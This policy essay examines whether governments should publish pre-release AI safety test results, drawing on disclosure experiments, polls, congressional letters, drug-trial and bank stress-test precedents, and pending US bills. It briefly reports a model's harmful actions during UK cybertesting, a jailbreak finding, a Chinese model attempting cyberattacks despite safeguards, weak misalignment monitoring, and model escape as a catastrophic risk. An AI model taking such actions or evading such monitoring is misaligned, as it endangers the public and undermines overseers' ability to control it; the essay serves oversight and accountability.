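The starting estimate of 10% in this example matters as much as the publication policy, and for some questions it would be far too low. The UK institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a reader might reasonably start with a 95% estimate that skilled testers can get past a new model's safeguards. If the agency published 80% of its successful attacks and 20% of its failed ones, the absence of a published result would lower that estimate only to about 83%, and the safeguards would still probably have failed.

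A serious finding before release also doesn't necessarily mean that the product on sale is dangerous, because the developer may have fixed the problem. A clean finding may be out of date or may reflect a weak test. So the formula estimates what the testers found, and the reader still has to judge what those findings mean for the product.

A reader can also learn from whether officials intervened. Suppose they visibly did so, for instance by delaying a release, after half of all serious findings and never after clean results. If a release went ahead without any sign of intervention, a reader who had put the chance of a serious finding at 10% would lower it to about 5.3%, even if the agency published nothing. This reasoning works best for dangers severe enough to force officials to act. It is much less useful for an ordinary weakness that they might leave the developer to fix.

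Readers can't easily infer a publication policy from past reports. In August 2026, the UK institute published a serious finding, the harmful actions by Mythos 5 that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines. But to estimate the share of serious findings the institute publishes, a reader would also need to know how many it has kept secret. A policy that the agency announced before seeing the results would partly make up for that missing information, provided the agency followed it.

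### How people respond to silence in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory, under conditions that should have favored it. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

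Everybody knew these rules, and disclosure was free. In theory, receivers should have guessed 1 whenever a sender was silent, and every sender with a higher number should have revealed it.

Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. If all senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, for example, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who ignores the reason for the silence will guess 3, the average of 1 through 5, which is twice as high.

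The researchers also asked participants what they expected others to do. Senders predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more. So senders hid bad numbers because they correctly expected withholding to benefit them, not because they had misunderstood the game.

When participants learned the true number after every round, receivers became more skeptical and senders disclosed more, which moved the results closer to unravelling. A column on voluntary disclosure on VoxEU, a website where economists discuss policy, concluded that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence".

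It would be hard to give people that kind of feedback about government AI tests. A participant in the laboratory could learn within seconds that a silent sender had a 1. Someone who buys an AI model may never find out what the government's testers saw, so they might learn nothing even after years of seeing results go unpublished.

Other laboratory studies have found more skepticism. In *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (1989), Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey had sellers choose whether to show buyers what they were bidding on. Behavior approached full disclosure as participants gained experience. In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (2020), Li and Schipper let sellers make truthful but vague statements about quality. Overall, participants reasoned fairly well about what a seller might be hiding, but those who had learned to do this with two levels of quality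 had difficulty applying the lesson to four. This suggests that skepticism learned in one market may not carry over to another.

Some people don't think about missing information at all. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) showed participants a selected set of signals and asked them to estimate an average. Many averaged only the signals they saw, even though they could have inferred something about the rest. A person who reads three favorable test results and doesn't ask how many others exist is making the same mistake.

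Evidence from real markets also suggests that companies can benefit from silence. Film distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 20% to 30% higher US box office revenue. Fans tended to be disappointed by the withheld films. The researchers acknowledged that distributors don't choose at random which films to withhold, so other differences between films may explain part of the revenue gap.

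In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) found partial unravelling among American salad dressings. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, all the low-fat dressings had them, but most of the fattier ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, which suggests that shoppers hadn't already assumed the worst about dressings without them.

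Strong performers sometimes withhold their results too. Luca and Smith (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure*, examined which rankings 240 business schools displayed on their websites. The top schools were the least likely to display their rankings, and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. A famous school may feel no need to advertise. Similarly, a leading AI developer might leave a favorable government result out of a system card because its customers already trust it.

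These studies are about sellers, and most participants in the experiments played for small sums. They are good evidence that people often fail to treat silence as a warning when they should. The finding doesn't apply when a rule keeps an agency silent about every result, because someone who ignored the silence would then be reasoning correctly.

### A case where the hidden evidence was worse

Outsiders seldom learn how secret evidence compares with what is public. One such comparison concerns a company's report on its own models, not a government test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some material removed, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,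 Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the nonprofit METR, assessed that argument using the internal version of the report.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They had less confidence in its safeguards and training. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read the public version closely would therefore have had too favorable a view of the monitoring, though not necessarily of the overall risk.

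One case can't show how often hidden evidence is worse, and this one is hard to generalize from because Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments, which counts in Anthropic's favor. But if a company did veto a review, the public might never hear of it, so published reviews may be more favorable than unpublished ones.

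Two weeks later, METR published work done under different terms. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. But METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

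In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's redactions did not prevent METR from publishing this conclusion, which was awkward for the company.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report explicitly noted. A reader can mostly disregard the missing material in that report, but should be much more cautious about the October assessment, where most of the best evidence is missing.

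Government testers could give readers the same kind of guidance without revealing the evidence. For example, when the UK institute withheld its biology findings on Sonnet and o1, it could have said whether the findings would have changed a reader's overall view of either model.

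## Does silence reassure the public and legislators?

In laboratory experiments, people often trust a silent seller too much. But a government agency isn't a seller, and the participants weren't deciding whether to trust an AI model. People might respond to an agency's silence in at least three ways, and each possibility leads to different predictions.

| Claim | Prediction about the public | Prediction about legislators |
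|---|---|---|
| Silence reassures, because people assume a tested model passed | People who learn that the government tested a model trust it more, even without a result | They cite the tests as a reason not to pass new laws |
| Silence alarms, because people suspect a cover-up | People who learn that a result is secret trust the model or the officials less | They demand results and explanations |
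| Silence goes unnoticed, because few people know the tests exist | Most people have never heard of the tests, and opinion doesn't move when publication stops | They rarely mention the tests |

The third claim can be true of most people while one of the others is true of the few who pay attention. Someone alarmed by a missing result may suspect that the model did badly, or may distrust the officials who are keeping the result secret.

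### How many people know about the tests

Pollsters do not appear to have asked Americans or Britons in 2025 or 2026 whether they know that their government tests AI models before release. The closest question was put to Australians. For the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), pollsters asked 2,010 adults in January 2026 whether they had heard anything about recent announcements on the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. 9% had, 81% had not, and 10% were unsure. The share who had heard about the institute may be even lower, since the question also covered the plan.

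The pollsters then described the institute as a way to strengthen Australia's ability to keep people safe from AI, and 57% said this approach would be effective. More than four in five of those people had not reported hearing of either announcement before the survey. This somewhat supports the first claim, because a short, friendly description of a safety body was enough to win people's confidence. But the description didn't mention unpublished results, and the question was about the institute, not any model it might test. The announcements were also recent, so the older American and British bodies may be better known.

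The American evidence is less direct. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, a week after a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for customers worldwide. Verasight asked them whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". Its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) connects this question to the dispute between Anthropic and the government. Of the respondents, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

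Some of that 56% may have disliked both options. But only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, so it's plausible that many didn't know about the dispute. The shutdown of two leading models was much easier to notice than a missing report, so if most people hadn't followed it, few are likely to have noticed that the US center had stopped writing reports on American models.

A panel survey gives similar evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July; 1,241 people took part in both rounds. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% answered "too little" in the first round and 68% in the second, a change small enough to be chance.

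Between the two rounds, President Trump signed the order creating the new review process, and the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its reports. The share answering "too little" did not fall, as it should have if news of a government testing program reassured people, or clearly rise, as it should have if the pause alarmed them. The comparison is rough because plenty of other AI news broke in those months and the question was about regulation in general.

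### What people want from the tests

Most likely voters supported testing when a pollster explained it to them. For AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, the AI Policy Institute told respondents that the federal government had been working with major companies to test advanced models before release, and gave them an argument for the tests and one against. Government safety testing was supported by 59% and opposed by 23%, while 18% weren't sure.

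The same voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. If learning about the voluntary tests had reassured them, fewer would presumably have wanted required ones. However, the poll had just mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which may have made them more cautious. Neither question mentioned whether the government would publish what it found, so the poll can't show how voters would feel about a secret result.

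In a Verasight survey, 89% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful systems, and 11% opposed it. The lack of a neutral option probably inflated support, but a majority would remain even after a large correction. However, the question asked about disclosure by companies, not by government agencies. People can also want to see test results without being worried that they haven't seen them.

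How people interpret an agency's silence probably depends on how much they trust the agency. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do so and 37% wanted each company to. Views of the government's role also differ by party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the US government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing. An agency's silence about a result might therefore reassure one party's voters and worry the other's, and an election could reverse those reactions.

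In a survey of 3,513 British residents, reported by the news site DIGIT, 72% said more regulation would make them feel better about AI, up from 62% in 2023. That suggests visible government action can reassure people. But the UK institute isn't a regulator, and the survey doesn't show whether voluntary tests would have the same effect.

### Testing as a reason for confidence

Officials and companies sometimes cite testing as a reason for confidence without giving any results. The AI Security Institute's website lists the work it does so that governments can "keep the public safe", and testing leading systems before release comes first. The institute publishes some of its findings, so readers can partly check that claim.

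In the United States, the public and legislators have had less to check. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST gave the number of evaluations and said the work served the public interest, but described no results. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the new testing framework "was complete by the deadline", but did not say what was in it. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, officials also told AI companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework while keeping the text private.

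The White House responded similarly when the Associated Press asked about the US center in the autumn. Its statement, as reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), mentioned a new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, but included no test findings.

Companies also have an interest in such arguments. In June the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane told reporters that the center was capable of "sophisticated testing" and should have a bigger part in evaluating models, according to *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026), a reposted news story. He based his case on the center's skill rather than its findings. System cards that acknowledge a government test without giving its findings may similarly reassure customers.

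None of these statements claims that a particular model passed, though a listener might assume that one did. The agencies evidently saw that risk in 2024, when they warned readers not to treat their findings as a sign that a model was safe. These examples show people offering reassurance, but they don't show that anyone accepted it.

### What the letters from Congress asked for

If silence reassured legislators, we would expect some of them to have argued that new laws were unnecessary because the government was already testing models. No member of Congress appears to have said this publicly. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, came closest when he grudgingly welcomed the June order as a belated "course correction" that could begin to deal with the effects of new models on critical infrastructure (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2026). Two months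 later he signed a letter complaining about how the administration was carrying out its policy.

That U.S. Senate letter (2026), dated 3 August, came from Warner and fellow Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. They objected to a "black-box" process. The government hadn't disclosed the security concern behind the June shutdown. That concern later turned out to be what the senators called "a narrow jailbreak finding". They worried that customers who couldn't predict the next shutdown would switch to Chinese models.

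The senators asked nine questions on matters such as the standards for judging a model, the legal authority for restricting it and a company's right to appeal. They did not ask for test results in any of the nine. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supported the administration's security efforts, complained about the missing results. In a letter dated 26 June, his office asked the White House to let the center publish its research, arguing mainly that open findings help other researchers and strengthen American industry. Budd didn't suggest that officials were hiding a dangerous result.

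Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, was more suspicious. On 13 August he asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the removal of two directors of the center, the deletion of documents about its testing agreements, and the decision to block its reports. His main concern, though, was propaganda in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish findings on this subject "as appropriate", but the center had left them out of its latest evaluations.

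In the August letters, only Khanna asked why the center's reports had stopped, a matter Budd had raised in June. The five senators asked about the center's role but did not mention its reports. No reply to any of the three letters appears to be public. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were still seeking answers, this time about the industry's influence on the framework.

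Other House members called instead for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies on 10 August, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). They wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. They clearly weren't reassured, but the quoted passages don't mention government tests, so their concern may have had nothing to do with unpublished results.

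### Legislating without the federal rules

The most detailed account of how secrecy affects a legislator comes from California State Senator Josh Becker, who chairs a committee on economic development and technology. He gave evidence for Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House framework in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Becker, 2026). At the end of August, the legislature was about to vote on SB 813, which would create a state commission and a voluntary process in which approved independent organizations would check developers' AI systems.

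Becker couldn't tell whether SB 813 covered the same ground as the federal framework, because no state legislator could read the framework. Legislators therefore couldn't decide whether to copy the federal approach, add to it or depart from it. Federal officials had also suggested that federal law might override state AI laws, so California risked conflicting with a text its legislators had never seen. Becker also had no answer for constituents who wanted to know whether the government could shut down another local company's models at about ninety minutes' notice.

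Becker's declaration is good evidence that secrecy made a legislator's work harder, but not that it reassured the legislature or frightened it into action, because the bill was moving forward anyway. Becker also supported SB 813 and wrote the declaration to help one side win a case. Most importantly, the complaint is about secret rules rather than secret test results. Becker couldn't have learned from a full set of Mythos 5 scores whether SB 813 clashed with the federal framework, but might have learned it from the framework's text, even with no scores released.

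### What people suspected

Civil society groups also focused on the rules. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but warned that keeping the whole text secret threatened "to erode public trust" and could help the largest companies shape the rules in their own favor. They added that Congress needed the text to write its own laws. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, so the complaint was not limited to the opposition party.

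But they feared different things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group that signed the letter, had told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Hendrix, 2026), Justin Hendrix, editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, raised the possibility of corruption. He wanted to investigate whether the program had favored government insiders or donors but couldn't do so without the documents. He did not allege that it had. The headline of *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) referred more bluntly to hiding corruption.

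People who noticed the secrecy seem to have read their existing fears into it, whether of overregulation, capture by big companies, corruption or an advantage for China. No one argued in these letters and declarations that a model must have failed its test because the government hadn't published the result. That restraint was sensible, since withholding all results reveals little about any particular model. The secrecy instead damaged confidence in the officials.

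### Arguments from a published result

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to argue for legislation. It cited the report's findings on biology and on the failure of the model's safeguards, and argued that a failure like this would lead to a recall in any other industry. It also pointed out that Anthropic had a better reputation for safety than its rivals and asked what risks the others might be creating. The group wanted Congress, at a minimum, to authorize the US center in law and empower it to support the development of safety standards.

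The group went further than the testers had, suggesting that the model's biology skills could help someone engineer a harmful agent, which the tests hadn't measured. People can still exaggerate published results, but opponents can check the report and point out the exaggeration.

Nor did publication win the argument. By the summer of 2026, Congress still hadn't written the center's responsibilities into law.

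Khanna's letter shows the difference between published and secret findings. Khanna quoted the two governments' conclusion that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, then asked how the Commerce Department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. Khanna had no recent finding on propaganda to quote, and so asked whether the center would test future models for it at all. Khanna couldn't tell whether the center had stopped measuring propaganda or had only stopped publishing the results.

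### Which claim fits, and how to find out

The third claim, that silence mostly goes unnoticed, fits the public best. The evidence is indirect. It comes from low awareness of a similar institute in Australia and from American surveys on related subjects. The first claim might become true if more people heard about the tests, because a brief description won over many Australians.

The second claim better fits the legislators who have spoken up, whose alarm is aimed mainly at officials. But the letters from Budd, Khanna and the two groups of senators represent at most nine of the 535 voting members of Congress, and members who find the tests reassuring or have never heard of them have no reason to write. The lack of a speech citing the tests as a reason not to act is also weak evidence, because legislators can ignore a bill without explaining why. All of these documents are American, so they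 show little about members of the UK Parliament.

A survey experiment could settle the question for the public. Researchers would first ask people whether they had heard of government tests of AI models. They would then describe a new model to everyone and randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

1. The description doesn't mention testing.
2. The government tested the model before release.
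3. The government tested the model and published nothing about it, though it has published results for other models.
4. The government tested the model and never publishes results for any model.

Everyone would then rate the model's safety and, separately, their trust in the officials. If the second group rated the model safer than the first did, knowing about the testing would be reassuring by itself. If the third group gave lower ratings than the second, silence would be alarming, and the two ratings would show whether people blamed the model or the officials. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether people find selective publication more suspicious than complete silence. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all.

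Legislators are too few and too busy for an experiment of that size. Researchers could instead search every congressional hearing and floor speech on AI since 2024 for mentions of government tests, and record whether the speaker used the tests to argue for or against a new law. Confidential interviews with the staff of randomly chosen members would help cover members who never raised the subject.

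## What publication rules have been tried elsewhere or proposed for AI?

Medicine and banking have long dealt with test results that some parties wanted to keep private. Researchers in both fields have measured what happened when those results stayed secret and when they became public.

### Drug trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For decades it didn't have to publish them, so the FDA could hold a full record of a drug's trials while doctors saw only the trials published in medical journals.

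Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers noted how FDA reviewers had judged each trial, then looked for a matching journal article.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if positive | Not published |
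|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Does not apply | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful. The articles also made the drugs' average effect look 32% larger than it was in the FDA's data, though each drug still beat a placebo in that data.

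Twenty-two of the 23 unpublished trials had not been positive. Nonpublication was therefore a very strong sign of a bad result, as the theory of unravelling predicts when a seller stays silent. But doctors couldn't use that sign because they mostly didn't know which trials were missing. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the articles or journals had rejected them.

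Congress had tightened the rules before the study came out. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of most drug and device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must post results within a year of collecting the main data, though they can get up to two more years if the product is awaiting approval. Fines can reach $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

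Many sponsors missed the deadline. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (64%), including 1,722 (41% of all the trials) on time. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. The government hadn't fined anyone, and the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021.

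That record is poor, but outsiders could calculate it because the register lists trials before their results are known. They can't do the same for the US center's evaluations because NIST hasn't listed them.

Reporting seems to have improved. In an update on four newer antidepressants, Turner and colleagues (2022) found that companies had openly published seven of 15 negative trials, compared with three of 36 in the older set. The law may have contributed, as may medical journals, which had begun to refuse unregistered trials. Registration can also expose weak evidence. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large, US government-funded trials of drugs or supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their main outcome in advance. Existing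 treatments had also improved in the meantime, which made it harder for new ones to show a benefit.

The comparison with AI is closest in who has the information. A government body has findings, a company writes the account most customers read, and the customers can't see what is missing. There is also a precedent for addressing the worry about revealing an unreleased product. The sponsor of a trial of an unapproved medical device registers the trial straight away, but the website normally doesn't show the entry until the device is cleared for sale. An AI register could likewise publish each entry on the day the model is released.

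The comparison with drug trials fits less well in other respects. A pill's formula stays fixed, so a trial from three years ago still applies to the product sold today, while a developer can change a model or its safeguards in a week. The FDA can insist on seeing every relevant trial because it can refuse approval. The US center and the UK institute see only what developers choose to share, so even their private files are incomplete. Researchers also choose a drug trial's main outcome beforehand, which made it possible to catch articles that had switched to a more favorable one without saying so, whereas the joint AI reports of 2024 set no pass mark.

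Then there is speed. Developers replace AI models so quickly that a one-year deadline would often produce reports on models few people still used.

### Bank examinations and stress tests

Bank regulators in the United States publish some findings but keep their examination ratings secret. Government examiners regularly inspect banks and rate them from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on matters such as capital, management and ready cash. The bank receives its rating but may not publish it, and FOIA has a separate exemption for examination reports.

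One reason for the secrecy is that bankers may tell examiners more if it won't appear in the newspapers. The other is that a bad rating, if published, could start a run. A bank lends out most of what people deposit, so it can't repay everybody at once. If depositors rush to withdraw their money, a weak bank that might have recovered will fail.

In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress test results for the 19 largest American bank groups, by name. These tests estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Ten of the 19 fell short, by a total of about $75 billion. No run followed. The Treasury had already promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it from investors. The Federal Reserve has continued to publish results from its regular tests, except in 2011, when it withheld the figures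 for individual banks.

Investors learned something from published bank stress test results. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that the market had largely worked out which banks would fall short in 2009, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger gaps than investors expected fell relative to the others. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, looked at later rounds as well. They measured the size of price movements regardless of direction, because good news for one bank and bad news for another can cancel out in an average. Prices moved more than usual and trading rose when results came out, and the effect was greater for riskier banks.

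Published test results can also falsely reassure people. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European regulators' stress test in July 2011, and governments had to rescue it that October. The test's recession scenario was too mild on the risks that brought the bank down, including its holdings of southern European government debt. An AI agency could mislead people in the same way if it published a clean result from a weak test.

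*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) concludes that disclosure is good for financial stability overall but identifies four ways it can do harm.

1. It can destroy insurance. Suppose ten banks know that one of them, nobody knows which, will lose $100 million. They could agree to pay $10 million each. Once a test reveals the unlucky bank, the other nine have no reason to sign.
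2. It can distort behavior, because managers start working to look good on the test.
3. It can cause an overreaction. Each depositor watches what other depositors will do about the news, so people give a public number more weight than its accuracy deserves.
4. It can discourage private research. Traders who expect an official result may stop looking for information themselves, and supervisors then learn less from market prices.

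The second danger carries over to AI most easily, because a developer that knows a public score is coming has a strong incentive to train for it. To limit the same problem with banks, the Federal Reserve for many years published results but kept much of its own modeling private, as the US center does with its unpublished test questions. In October 2025, after banking groups had sued, the Fed proposed publishing the models too. The fourth danger seems minor, because Flannery and colleagues found no sign that bank disclosures had reduced private research, and outsiders can't study an unreleased model anyway.

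The first and third reasons for keeping bank examinations secret depend on features of banking that AI mostly lacks. Publishing a bad examination result can start a run that makes the bank fail, whereas reporting that a model's safeguards are weak doesn't make them weaker. The report may attract attackers, which is a reason to fix the fault before publishing. But if customers leave for a safer model, that hurts the developer, not the public. So the strongest reason for secrecy in banking doesn't apply to a model already on sale. The argument about candor still applies, because developers hand over prototypes and internal records that they would guard more closely if everything became public.

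Banks have to take part in the stress tests, and the Federal Reserve publishes all their results on the same day, so readers don't have to wonder why a bank is missing. The tests also use the same ratio to measure each bank's capital. AI testers have no common measure, and because companies give them access voluntarily, they can't promise to cover every company.

### The FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have proposed making AI assessment compulsory. The most detailed clauses on publication are in the 22 July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who are from opposing parties, led the group that introduced it the next day (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

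The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the official would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the private organizations that check developers' work.

The bill would require every developer of a frontier model to publish a report on the model no later than the day of release. The report would cover each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its own safety framework, the results, and the extent to which it used a third party. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon or a model escaping control. The bill would also make it illegal to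 knowingly give a false impression.

The second kind of report concerns only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a licensed private assessor, which would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling its risks. The assessor would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The report would have to describe any important limits the company had placed on the assessor's access.

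Developers could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public or national security. They would have to describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it. The Under Secretary would automatically get an unredacted copy of the release-day report.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general request a review of redactions in the assessors' reports. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. If a company received a report on 1 March and published it with redactions on 31 March, and an attorney general objected on 5 April, the decision might not come until 5 May. That is 65 days after the company got the report, and at the pace of model releases in 2026, a newer model could be on sale by then.

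Several clauses would leave less public than the headline duties suggest:

- An assessor that discovered an earlier clean finding no longer held would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the ones most likely to contain bad news could stay private.
- A developer that released a model under confidentiality for security reasons could postpone its public report until a release without those terms. The bill sets no maximum delay. This might suit a restricted release like that of Mythos 5.1.
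- The assessors' reports and supporting material would be exempt from FOIA once the Under Secretary had them. A journalist who thought a redaction too broad couldn't use a FOIA lawsuit to test it, and only officials could start the bill's own review.
- Developers would send the Under Secretary a summary every three months of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those summaries would be confidential.

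Congress would learn the most in an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary ordered a developer to suspend or restrict a model, four committees would receive the order, its basis and any technical assessment within three days, in unclassified form as far as practicable. The Secretary would publish final orders and explain any redactions. The committees would also receive provisional orders, which can last 45 days, but the Secretary wouldn't have to publish them. After the government forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, senators were still asking for the reasons in August.

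Outside emergencies, lawmakers would get much less. Starting in 2028, an annual report would give them anonymous, combined information about safety incidents. The U.S. House bill doesn't direct the Under Secretary to send them the unredacted assessments, though a committee could ask for them.

The July text's largest omission is that it doesn't require the US center, the NSA or any other agency to announce a pre-deployment test or publish what it found. Apart from emergency orders, the duties to publish results fall on companies. A government finding would appear in the release-day report only if the test was part of the developer's own safety framework. Otherwise, the developer might just have to acknowledge that a third party had helped, and the bill doesn't specify whether a government agency counts as one.

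### The later bills

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, and two rival bills had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on publishing test results, but the revised version and both rival bills leave stronger state laws in place.

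Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private organizations would do the checking, as in the FRONTIER Act. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies who would "evaluate the risks, report them and ensure transparency". That phrase could mean reporting to a regulator or to the public.

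Licensing would make AI regulation more like drug regulation. If advanced models needed approval before going on sale, customers could infer from a model's release that the regulator had found it acceptable, which is more than they can infer from a voluntary test today. They still wouldn't know whether the model had passed easily or which weaknesses the regulator had decided to tolerate. The FDA answers some of these questions about approved drugs by publishing its reviews.

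Of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act would most change who holds the test results. Instead of relying on private assessors, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The outline's three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promised incident reporting and "increased transparency from frontier labs" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their announcement doesn't mention publishing the government's own findings, though the bill would depend on those findings more than rival proposals would.

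Most publication rules start from the day of release, which is also a problem for tests done before a company uses a model internally. The company may use a powerful model for months and never release it, and the rule would then never take effect, however serious the test results.

None of the three bills is law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin. Their comparison covers who would test, who could block a release and what would happen to state laws, but not trade secrets, reports to Congress or publication. The clauses on those omitted topics may be the most likely to change as the bills are revised, because they matter a great deal to companies and get little press coverage.

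Other proposals would strengthen government testing without settling who sees the results. A bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have the Energy Department start standardized evaluations, some of them classified, within 90 days. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put the US center's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. A legal mandate would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center, but wouldn't by itself stop the administration from telling the center not to publish its results.

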